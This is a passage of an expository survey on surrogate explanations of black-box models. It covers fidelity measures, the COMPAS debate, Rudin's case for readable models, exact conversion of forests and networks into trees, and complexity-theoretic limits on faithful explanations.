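where $D_k$ is the disagreement within region $A_k$. Burger demonstrated the effect with local surrogates of a small neural network. The experiment used 50 points at which the network was almost undecided between two classes, and fitted a simple model around each. Mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but 0.1094 close to the point itself, and skill fell from 0.742 to 0.258. Given how the experiment generated its test inputs, only about 4% of them would fall in that inner region, so the errors there had little effect on the average.

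A region can also be a group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity by sex or race on four datasets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They tested local and global surrogates of two kinds of black box. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. Giving the groups equal weight when training the surrogates narrowed some of these gaps but did not close them.

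### Features the model never uses

Now suppose the shop also records the billing currency, and bills every home card in the home currency and every foreign card in a foreign one. A surrogate could pass a payment when the currency and the delivery country match, and block it otherwise. This surrogate agrees with the screen on every payment in the records, so its fidelity is 100% and its skill is 1. Yet currency is not one of the screen's two features. A customer who relied on this surrogate might switch to another currency and find the payment still blocked.

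Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. The journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model fits a curved relationship badly, and race, which is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, can absorb part of the error. Rudin offers this as a possibility, since COMPAS is secret. The argument does not affect ProPublica's other finding, the difference in false alarms between Black and white defendants, because that comparison did not need a surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues, and Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a high-fidelity surrogate can also mislead in the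 other direction, making a model look fairer or more trustworthy than it is.

An analyst with query access can settle the question for the payment screen by running the screen on a foreign card payment billed in the home currency. The currency surrogate gives the wrong output for every such payment. ProPublica had only records of past scores, so it could not run this kind of test.

Separating linked features can produce impossible inputs as well as unusual ones. Burger generated variants of people in US census data by adding random noise to five features, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the variants broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative. Preserving the correlations between features made almost no difference (73.20% against 72.86%). This is probably because many people in the data have no capital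 gains or losses, so both values are zero. Symmetric noise makes each zero negative half the time, so three quarters of these people's variants contain at least one impossible value.

### Equally good surrogates that disagree

Fidelity on the shop's records gives no reason to prefer the card-country surrogate to the currency surrogate. Exact ties like this are unusual, but near-ties are common. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, trained a random forest on each of eight datasets and extracted 100 trees from each forest, generating new inputs for each tree. On five datasets, all 100 trees were different. They counted two trees as different if even one threshold differed, so some of the trees may have been nearly identical. Every tree agreed with its forest on roughly 80% of cases.

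Zhou and colleagues then tried to make extraction repeatable. At each node, their algorithm compares the best split with its rivals and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would favour another split. If this is too high, it generates more inputs. Write $\Delta$ for the difference in gain between two splits, $\sigma^2$ for the variance that a single input contributes to the estimate of that difference, and $z_\alpha$ for a constant set by the acceptable risk. The number of inputs must satisfy

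$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the difference between two splits thus quadruples the number of inputs needed. If currency and card country always match in the generated inputs, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of inputs is enough. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 inputs per split. The most common tree then appeared in 86 of 100 extractions for a depression questionnaire, but in 13 of 100 for a dataset on cars. Agreement with the forests did not change significantly, so an analyst who looked only at agreement would not have noticed the improvement.

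*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports a similar limit. Larger samples generally made the surrogates more stable, but the stabilizing procedure seemed to provide no benefit for trees up to seven levels deep on breast cancer data.

Comparing the trees' regions is a more forgiving test than comparing their structure. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, use the Rand index. Take every pair among $n$ inputs, and let $n_{11}$ be the number of pairs that both trees put in the same leaf and $n_{00}$ the number that both trees put in different leaves. The index is

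$$RI = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Small changes in a threshold barely affect this score. Two trees with identical regions can have different interpretations, although Herbinger and colleagues assume otherwise. For the payment screen, a tree that tests currency and a tree that tests card country divide the payments in the shop's records identically. Their Rand index is 1, but a customer would draw different conclusions from them.

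Surrogates other than trees can also disagree in this way. In Burger's census experiment, changing how the method sampled its inputs changed the local surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in fidelity. Engineers who replace slow simulations with fast surrogates face the same problem, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting physical explanations of one system. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect.

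The effect applies to black boxes too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that another training run could have produced an equally good network that works differently inside. Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes one arbitrary model among many. This is a serious objection if the user wants to learn about the data, but it matters much less to a customer with a blocked payment, because the shop runs only one screen.

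### Close to the network, further from the truth

Surrogates are sometimes used to learn about the world as well as about a model, on the assumption that a close copy of an accurate model must have captured what makes it accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this assumption with linear surrogates of networks that predict a number. The linearity score of a network $b$ is

$$\lambda(b) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (b(x) - c(x))^2}{\text{variance of } b(x)},$$

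where $c$ is the linear function closest to $b$. A score of 1 means that the network behaves exactly like a linear model, and a score of 0 means that the best linear copy is no better than a constant. It is the same as Burger's skill with the network's average output as the reference.

For two datasets, Eshbaugh compared the network, a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs, and a linear baseline trained on the true values. The last three columns show how much of the variation in the true values each model accounted for ($R^2$).

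| Dataset | Linearity score | Network | Linear baseline | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The artificial data followed the curve $x \sin x$ between −4 and 4, with some noise. The curve is symmetric about zero, so it has no overall linear trend. On the insurance data, the surrogate's predictions were close to the network's, but it predicted costs worse than the baseline. The network's advantage over the baseline apparently came from the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate did not capture.

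Linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data, so no linear surrogate can beat the baseline there. This makes it less surprising that the insurance surrogate did worse than the baseline, but the size of the gap, 0.11, is harder to explain. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same cases, a gap that large would mean that most of the network's own error, 0.13 of the variation, followed a linear pattern. A simple correction could then have raised the network's score to about 0.98. A difference in how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models seems at least as likely. The paper refers to several cases in which surrogates did worse than baselines, but its reported results include only the insurance case.

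The result also does not hold for surrogates in general. Trepan's trees were more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned from the data. Unlike linear regression, tree-learning algorithms do not normally find the best possible model, so a surrogate can do better.

Eshbaugh's third test used house prices in California. The network and its surrogate learned from areas in the middle 80% of the income distribution. The linearity score was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth, but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth. In the middle range, the network predicted prices better than the surrogate, with a typical error of 0.519 compared with 0.718. In the richest tenth, the network did worse, with an error of 0.927 compared with 0.841. Fidelity was about the same in both groups, so a fidelity score does not show when the network has become the worse predictor.

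### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that nobody should rely on surrogates in high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment. A surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong about the model 10% of the time. A user who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust any of its explanations, and so has no grounds to trust the model. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may use different features from the model. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Surrogates also make debugging harder, because developers have to check two models instead of one.

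Rudin's alternative is to train a readable model from the start. She argues that this usually does not reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, although many researchers assume that it does. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them.

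COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS learned a list of three rules that predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS does on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin suggests a law under which, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box if an equally good readable model existed. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

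Rudin writes that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity, but *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts small networks into rule lists that give the same output on every possible input. How much the wrong 10% matters also depends on who is using the surrogate. Anyone who can run the black box can compare the two outputs for the case at hand and discard the surrogate's explanation if they differ. A defendant who knows their own score can do the same for that score. This check does not detect a surrogate that gives the right output using the wrong features, so that is the more serious objection.

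Rudin's remedy also requires control over which model is used. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people can explain old or inaccessible systems only after the fact. Rudin says COMPAS would be readable if it were not secret. A court can refuse to buy a secret score, but a defendant, like the shop's customer, cannot choose which model is used.

Hatherley and colleagues support their defence of inexact explanations with a study of lung lesions. When an AI system highlighted parts of the X-ray, teams of radiologists working with it were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the system alone. The radiologists were also more likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. But highlighted images are not global surrogates, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations made teams perform worse.

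User studies discussed in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* suggest that people can find a neural network with SHAP explanations both accurate and explainable. This is weak evidence against Rudin, because people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

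*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues, by contrast, that researchers should refine and validate explanations rather than abandon them, and that even a model's unsound judgments can be instructive. The diabetes example supports this view, since the researchers used the surrogate only to decide where to look and then checked the forest itself.

Rudin's position is hardest to defend when the black box performs better. *Stop comparing spells*, which favours interpretable methods, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements and catches 75% of cases; the other combines hundreds in ways nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. The paper first replies that such gaps often arise because developers have put too little effort into the readable model. That may be true, but it does not help a hospital that has to choose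 today. Rudin's proposed law would not forbid the second model, since it applies only when a readable model performs equally well. She reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but her examples come mainly from structured records and do not settle whether problems involving images or text require one.

Readable models also need explaining. *No silver bullet* argues that an explanation a person reads off a tree or rule list may be correct but contain many unnecessary conditions. Someone who follows the CORELS list for a 30-year-old with five prior offences first checks that neither age rule applies, but the five offences are enough to determine the prediction, whatever the person's age or sex. Software can efficiently find minimal explanations like this one for trees and rule lists, including those used as surrogates.

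For decisions based on structured records, Rudin's weaker proposal is hard to argue against, because training a readable model for comparison takes little effort relative to the harm a bad decision can do. The argument against using surrogates at all is less convincing. It gives good reason not to rely on their explanations untested, but an analyst can still use surrogates to find patterns and then check those patterns in the black box.

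### What to report beside fidelity

A fidelity score should come with a description of the inputs used to compute it, including whether they are real or generated and which links between features they preserve. The table compares three surrogates of the payment screen. The last column uses test payments in which the billing currency never matches the card country and all four combinations of card and delivery country are equally common.

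| Surrogate | All recorded payments | Passed payments | Blocked payments | Mismatched currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Currency and delivery country | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Card country and delivery country | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the true answers are known, the analyst should also report fidelity on the cases the black box gets wrong. A surrogate that corrects those mistakes makes the model look better than it is. On the unusual breast cancer cases in *NeuroRule*, the short rule sets made so few mistakes that they could have reproduced at most 31% of the network's errors, so a doctor could not use them to learn where the network fails.

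*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how much of the data a surrogate covers and where it is unreliable. One way to find unreliable regions is to label each test input "agree" or "disagree" and train a small decision tree to predict the label. A branch that predicts "disagree", such as "over 80 with no previous visits", marks a group for whom the surrogate should not be used. This works only if the test set includes enough of these people.

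The analyst can report stability by repeating the extraction many times, as Zhou and colleagues did, and counting how often each feature appears in the first few splits. This count can mislead when features are linked. If currency and card country always match, an algorithm that breaks ties by column order will choose the same one every time and appear perfectly stable. Shuffling the columns between extractions would expose the tie.

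## Surrogates that reproduce a model exactly, and how large they must be

An exact surrogate agrees with the black box on every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% on any test set, including one drawn from a rare group of people. Its output cannot depend on a feature that the black box ignores, because the two would then disagree on some input. Every model with a finite number of possible inputs has at least one exact surrogate, a table that lists each input with its output. Such a table soon becomes too long to read as the number of features grows, so the analyst has to look for a shorter surrogate.

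### Merging a forest into one tree

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, showed how to replace a random forest with the smallest single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. They took the name from the born-again trees that Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996, which only approximate the forest.

Every split in a forest compares one feature with a threshold, as in "age over 50". Together, the thresholds that the trees use for a feature cut its range into intervals. Thresholds of 30, 50 and 65, for example, cut age into four. Choosing one interval for each feature defines a box, which Vidal and colleagues call a cell. Two inputs in the same cell give the same answer to every test in every tree, so the forest must give them the same output. If feature $j$ has $h_j$ thresholds and there are $p$ features, then

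$$\text{number of cells} = \prod_{j=1}^{p} (h_j + 1).$$

The number of cells grows quickly. Ten small trees with 51 leaves in all have 41 splits. If these splits use 40 different thresholds, five on each of eight features, there are $6^8$ cells, or about 1.7 million.

To find the smallest tree, the algorithm works with regions, which are boxes made of one or more neighbouring cells. Let $\Phi(R)$ be the smallest depth of a tree that matches the forest throughout region $R$. If every cell in $R$ has the same output, a single leaf is enough and $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise the tree has to begin with some split, which divides $R$ into a left part $R_1$ and a right part $R_2$, and the best choice gives

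$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits}} \bigl\{ 1 + \max\{\Phi(R_1), \Phi(R_2)\} \bigr\}.$$

The payment screen has four cells. After a split on the card country, each part contains one cell that passes and one that blocks, so each part needs one more split, and the depth of the tree is $1 + \max\{1, 1\} = 2$. Ordinary tree learners have difficulty finding the first split because it has no gain by itself. This method doesn't have that difficulty because its choice of split is based on the size of the finished tree.

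A forest with 1.7 million cells of this kind has about 38 billion regions, far too many to examine one by one. The algorithm stores the answer for each region it has solved. When the aim is to minimize depth, it can also find the best threshold for splitting a region by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. This works because a region needs a tree at least as deep as any smaller region inside it. Moving the threshold to the right enlarges the left part and shrinks the right part, so if the left part already needs the deeper tree, moving the threshold further right cannot help. To minimize the number of leaves, the algorithm has to consider every threshold, which takes longer.

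### Why even checking a copy is hard

Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody has found one. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of three-part statements, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", can all be true at once.

The proof turns any list of $k$ clauses into a forest. It gives each clause a small tree that votes "true" when the clause holds, and adds $k-1$ trees that always vote "false". "True" wins only if all $k$ clause trees vote for it, which makes the vote $k$ to $k-1$. The forest therefore outputs "true" for some input exactly when all the clauses can be true at once.

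The simplest possible surrogate is a tree with a single leaf that always outputs "false". Even checking whether this tree matches a given forest of this kind is NP-hard, because a fast method for doing so would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Random testing can easily miss a mismatch. If only one of $2^{50}$ inputs makes all the clauses true, the one-leaf tree will almost certainly agree with the forest on any sample an analyst could realistically draw. A few thousand random queries can establish with high confidence that fidelity is above 99%, but not that it is 100%.

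### How large the exact trees were

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and Vidal and colleagues solved several realistic cases. They trained forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep, on six datasets with between 7 and 17 features. The table shows the average number of leaves across ten forests for each dataset. The last column is for pruned versions of the minimum-depth trees.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree, minimum depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
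|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO credit data | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

In principle, an analyst can always build an exact tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For ten trees with eight leaves each, this could produce a tree 30 levels deep with about a billion leaves. The minimum-depth trees were much smaller, with an average depth of 9.3 and 567 leaves, but still too large for most people to read.

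Tree sizes varied widely around these averages. On the FICO data, the exact tree with the fewest leaves had 4 leaves for one forest and 107 for another, although both forests were trained by the same procedure on overlapping data. On three datasets, these trees had fewer leaves on average than the forests they copied. Vidal and colleagues had chosen datasets on which a forest clearly outperformed a single tree grown by the usual algorithm, CART, yet on HTRU2 a readable tree with about 12 leaves matched the forest exactly. This supports Rudin's view that a performance gap may come from failing to find a good readable model.

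### What pruning gives up

Many branches of the exact trees describe inputs that never occur in the training data. Vidal and colleagues therefore checked each split from the bottom up. If no training example reached one side, they removed the split and kept the other side. This pruning reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33. When they started instead from the trees with the fewest leaves, pruning left an average of 16.

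Average accuracy was 0.804 before pruning and 0.803 after. These figures measure agreement with the true labels, not with the forest. A pruned tree still matches the forest on every training example, because pruning removes only branches that no training example reaches, but it may differ from the forest on other inputs.

How much this matters depends on why the removed branches were empty. Some describe impossible people, such as pregnant men, and can be removed without loss. Others describe cases that have not occurred yet. If the card and address countries matched in all of a shop's past payments, pruning an exact copy of the payment screen would remove both blocking leaves. The pruned tree would then pass every payment, including the first one with a foreign card and a home address, which the original screen would block.

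### Larger forests and approximate copies

Minimizing depth took 6.7 seconds on average, while minimizing the number of leaves took almost four minutes. Computing time rises exponentially with the number of features. More training data made the problem easier because the trees in the forest chose more similar thresholds and there were fewer cells.

Vidal and colleagues also built a faster version that remains exact but does not look for the smallest tree. At each region, it samples 1,000 cells and chooses the split that best separates their outputs. If all 1,000 cells have the same output, a solver either proves that the whole region does or finds an exception, in which case splitting continues. This took 0.28 seconds on average and produced trees with about 20% more leaves than the minimum. It also ran in under a minute on a dataset with 50 features and more than 130,000 cases. However,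 the forests were small. Many forests in use contain a hundred or more deep trees, and these results give no reason to think that exact copies of those would be readable.

Some later work has given up exactness to control size. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi, 2024) fixes the surrogate tree's depth in advance at the maximum depth of the trees in the forest. To compensate, the method allows splits that combine several features in a weighted sum, and it favours features that the forest uses often. It then searches for the tree that agrees best with the forest on the available examples. The fixed depth limits the tree's size, but each split is harder to read and the tree is no longer guaranteed to reproduce the forest exactly. TRA, which recovers a forest through counterfactual queries, keeps that guarantee but does not make the copy smaller.

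### Exact conversion of neural networks

In principle, many neural networks can be copied exactly, although Vidal and colleagues considered such copies usually out of reach because networks are highly nonlinear. A common type of unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once an analyst knows which units have a positive sum, the rest of the network's calculation reduces to a single weighted sum of the features. A tree can therefore copy the network by testing one unit after another and ending each branch with a linear rule.

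A network with two ReLUs can implement the payment screen. Its inputs are the card country $a$ and the delivery country $d$, each coded as 1 for home and 0 for foreign. One unit computes $\max(0, a - d)$, the other computes $\max(0, d - a)$, and the network blocks the payment if their sum is above one half. The matching tree first tests whether $a - d$ is positive and blocks the payment if so. Otherwise, it tests whether $d - a$ is positive, blocks the payment if so, and passes it if not. This tree has three leaves, one fewer than a tree that tests one country at a time.

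Larger networks produce far more branches. Twenty ReLUs in a single layer divide the inputs into at most 211 regions with two features and at most 616,666 with ten. Each test also involves a weighted sum of many features, so even one branch of the tree may be hard to understand, and the whole tree, though an exact copy, would be no more readable than the network.

*NN2Rules*, the 2022 method that turns networks into exact rule lists, avoids the second difficulty because its rules use the features themselves. The number of rules can still grow very quickly with the number of features, so the method suits small networks.

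### The shortest description of any kind

Even a simple model can need a large exact tree. Suppose a version of the payment screen has 20 features, each either home or foreign, and passes a payment when an even number of them are foreign. Changing any one feature changes the output, so every branch of an exact tree has to test all 20. The tree needs $2^{20}$ leaves, more than a million, although the rule can be stated in one short sentence.

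Kolmogorov complexity avoids this dependence on a particular format. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator included. The measure is useful for proofs but not for audits, since no algorithm can calculate it for every function.

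In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to prove what he calls the complexity gap theorem. Let $b$ be a model and $c$ an explanation that also gives an output for every input. If $K(c)$ is smaller than $K(b)$ by more than a constant, the two outputs differ for at least one input.

The theorem amounts to the observation that a function cannot be simpler than itself. Suppose that $b$ and $c$ agree on every input. They are then the same function, so the shortest program for $c$ also computes $b$. $K(b)$ therefore cannot be larger than $K(c)$, which contradicts the theorem's assumption. The argument does not involve AI, learning or human understanding, and it works even without the constant.

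The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's behaviour, not with the model as its developers built it. If a network with a million weights computes the payment screen's rule, its Kolmogorov complexity is small, and the theorem allows a one-line exact explanation.

### How often a simpler explanation must be wrong

The gap theorem guarantees at least one disagreement but does not establish how many there are. If the screen with 20 features reversed its usual output for 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, a program that computes the screen exactly would usually need about 11,500 extra bits to identify them. An explanation that left them out would be far simpler and would still agree with the screen on 99.9% of all possible inputs.

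For completely random functions, the loss is much greater. Suppose that a coin toss decides the output for every combination of 20 yes-or-no features. Any particular explanation will agree with the result on about half of the inputs, and the probability that it agrees on at least three quarters is at most $e^{-2^{20}/8}$. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of at most $k$ bits, so the probability that any of them does this well is below

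$$2^{k+1} e^{-2^{20}/8}.$$

This is negligible as long as $k$ is clearly below 189,000 bits, or about 18% of the length of the full table of outputs. Rao states the result for explanations almost as long as the full table, which the calculation does not support. In any case, a trained model is not a random function. Training works because the data contain regularities, and a good model reproduces many of them.

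Rao also considers functions whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate $L$ as the input changes. An analyst can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into small cubes and assigning each cube a single value. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, keeping the error within $L/10$ takes 64 squares for two features and about a trillion cubes for ten.

This shows that a trillion values are enough, but not that they are necessary. A linear model with ten features meets the same condition, and 11 numbers describe it completely. Rao offers a lower bound as proof that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but when rearranged, the bound only requires the description length to grow roughly in proportion to the number of features. The hardest functions of this kind do need exponentially long descriptions, but a particular trained model may not be one of them.

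Rao concludes that no regulation can simultaneously allow unrestricted AI capabilities, require explanations people can understand, and demand negligible error. The gap theorem supports this only if "negligible" means zero. A regulator who accepts 99.9% agreement needs evidence about the particular model.

### Performance, explanation length and complexity

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They consider models that, like language models, choose outputs with certain probabilities. Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y$ for input $x$. A good model gives the right output a high probability, so its log-perplexity, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, is low. The log-perplexity is 1 bit when that probability is one half and 10 bits when it is 1 in 1,024.

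In their definition, a completely faithful explanation $e_x$ is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output for input $x$, to any precision. Let $\ell(e_x)$ be its length in bits, and let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. Averaged over the inputs and correct outputs that occur in practice,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(e_X)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y \mid X)\bigr] - \text{small terms}.$$

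The small terms are a constant that is the same for all models and a term about twice the logarithm of the explanation's length. If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma, because a complex environment, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Each possible output is assigned a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability. A binary number that falls well inside a segment identifies its output. Likelier outputs have longer segments, so they need fewer digits. An output with probability $Q(y \mid x)$ needs at most about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + 4$ digits.

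The input $x$, the explanation and this number are enough to reconstruct $y$, because the explanation gives the length of every segment. The explanation and the number, together with a fixed decoding program, therefore form a program that produces $y$ from $x$. The shortest such program cannot be longer than this one, which gives the inequality. The logarithmic term is the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends and the number begins.

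### How long an explanation the inequality can force

A program can produce any output by printing it, so $C(y \mid x)$ is at most the length of the output plus a constant. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation to be much longer than a single output.

If a chatbot gives 500-word answers, the inequality can require an explanation of at most about 500 words. It would require that many only if the answers were impossible to compress and the model predicted them almost with certainty. Ordinary English compresses well, so the real requirement would be lower. Even a 500-word explanation would take no longer to read than the answer, about two minutes at the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute.

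For a classifier with two outputs, such as the payment screen, the output is a single bit, so the inequality imposes no constraint. Images contain far more data than text, so the upper limit is higher for image generators, but the requirement approaches that limit only if a prompt almost completely determines the correct image. Otherwise many images are possible, and the log-perplexity is high enough to account for most of what the inequality requires.

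Suzuki and Wang give an example in which their inequality does impose a meaningful constraint. The input is always the same, and the correct output is always the same long string, which no short program can produce. A perfect model always returns this string, so a completely faithful explanation must contain all the information in it. Even then, the explanation is only about as long as one output.

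They point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. This is true, but it is a very weak requirement for an explanation that has to cover every input. An exact description of a large language model probably has to be enormous, but neither this inequality nor the number of weights shows that. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits, while someone reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. Reading the weights would therefore take 14 years, but a shorter description of the same behaviour could still exist.

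Another proof by Suzuki and Wang shows that exactness may matter little. They take a simple probability distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another, chosen to be very hard to describe. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify that output, so it can be arbitrarily long, yet the original distribution predicts almost equally well. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This is sensible advice, but it rests more on experience with large models than on the inequality. The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave nearly faithful ones to future work.

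### When a small exact tree can be found

These limits do not apply to a network that has learned a simple rule. Such a network has a short exact surrogate, and the difficulty is finding it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies when this is possible. Distillation replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it, and can be used to build a global surrogate. In the paper's definition, a distillation algorithm receives the complete model, including its weights, and a random sample of inputs. With high probability, it must return a simpler model that disagrees with the original on no more than a chosen share of inputs.

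Query access is enough to recover some rules exactly. Suppose the payment screen has 50 additional features that it ignores. An analyst can take one payment that passes and one that the screen blocks, and change the first into the second one feature at a time. At some step the output switches, and the feature changed there must matter. The analyst can find it in about six queries by repeatedly halving the list of changes. The analyst then repeats the search with that feature held fixed to find the other feature that matters, and completes the table with four more queries. Boix-Adserà cites a more general earlier result that if a model depends on only a few features, an algorithm can recover it exactly with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

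Trees are harder, since different branches may use different features and the tree as a whole may use many. With query access alone, the problem is NP-hard. Boix-Adserà therefore looks inside the network and makes an additional assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of activations of all the network's internal units for input $x$. The hypothesis holds for a condition, such as "card is home and delivery is foreign", if there are weights $w$ of limited size for which

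$$w \cdot \varphi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the condition holds for } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The assumption is that this is true of every path in the hidden tree, including partial paths that start at the root.

The algorithm begins with conditions on one feature and tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can represent each of them. It adds one more feature to the conditions that pass, tests again, and repeats this up to the depth of the tree. Boix-Adserà proved that a network can represent only a limited number of such conditions with small weights, so the list of passing conditions stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles these conditions into the tree that agrees best with the network. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the running time grows polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it can also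 grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

He tested the method on networks trained to reproduce random trees over 100 yes-or-no features, with five trees of each depth from two to five. With enough tests, the method recovered the trees of depth two to four perfectly. At depth five, it recovered four of the five trees completely and agreed with the fifth on 97% of inputs. This took about 540,000 tests per network, 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search would need.

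The assumption can fail even for a very simple network. The two-ReLU version of the payment screen has identical activations when both countries are home and when both are foreign, so no weighted sum of the activations can show whether the card is from home or whether the delivery address is. An exact tree has to start with one of these two questions, so the algorithm would discard the first step it needs. The networks in the experiment had many more units and evidently represented the necessary conditions. But they had learned from data labelled by a small tree, so a small exact surrogate was sure to exist. Boix-Adserà did not test networks trained on real data, which may have no small exact surrogate.

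With unlimited computing time, the number of sample inputs needed depends only on the acceptable error and risk of failure, however many candidate models there are, provided the simpler class of models can match every original model as closely as desired. When the best available surrogate is imperfect, as is usual with short trees, the number can be much larger, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

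### Which questions are harder for the whole model

In principle, any question about a model's outputs can be answered from an exact surrogate, but some answers can still be hard to extract. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how much computation the same question takes for a single prediction and for a whole model. Its main example is sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient for one input if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input.

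Under the CORELS rules, the number of prior offences is a sufficient set for the 30-year-old with five prior offences. The globally sufficient set also includes age and sex, because each changes the prediction for someone. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set for different types of model.

| Type of model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
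| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Harder than for all inputs | Easier than for one input, but still hard |

"Polynomial time" means a reasonably fast algorithm exists. Nobody has found an algorithm for the NP-complete and coNP-complete tasks that is fast in every case.

To explain one prediction of a linear model, an analyst can rank the features by how strongly they support the output and fix them in that order until the remaining features cannot change it. The global question of whether a feature can affect any prediction is harder, because even a feature with a tiny weight matters if some combination of the others brings the total close enough to the threshold. Ruling that out may require searching a huge number of combinations.

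For trees and networks, by contrast, finding the smallest sufficient set is harder for a single prediction than for the whole model. A single prediction can have a very large number of different sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed, and finding the smallest means searching among them. Bassan and colleagues proved that a whole model has only one such set, so an algorithm can remove features one at a time, in any order, and always arrive at it. Checking whether a feature can be removed is fast for a tree but may be slow for a network, because a network can encode 3-SAT just as a forest can. Bassan and colleagues also found that, for both trees and networks, it is harder to identify features that make no difference to a single prediction than features that make no difference to the whole model.

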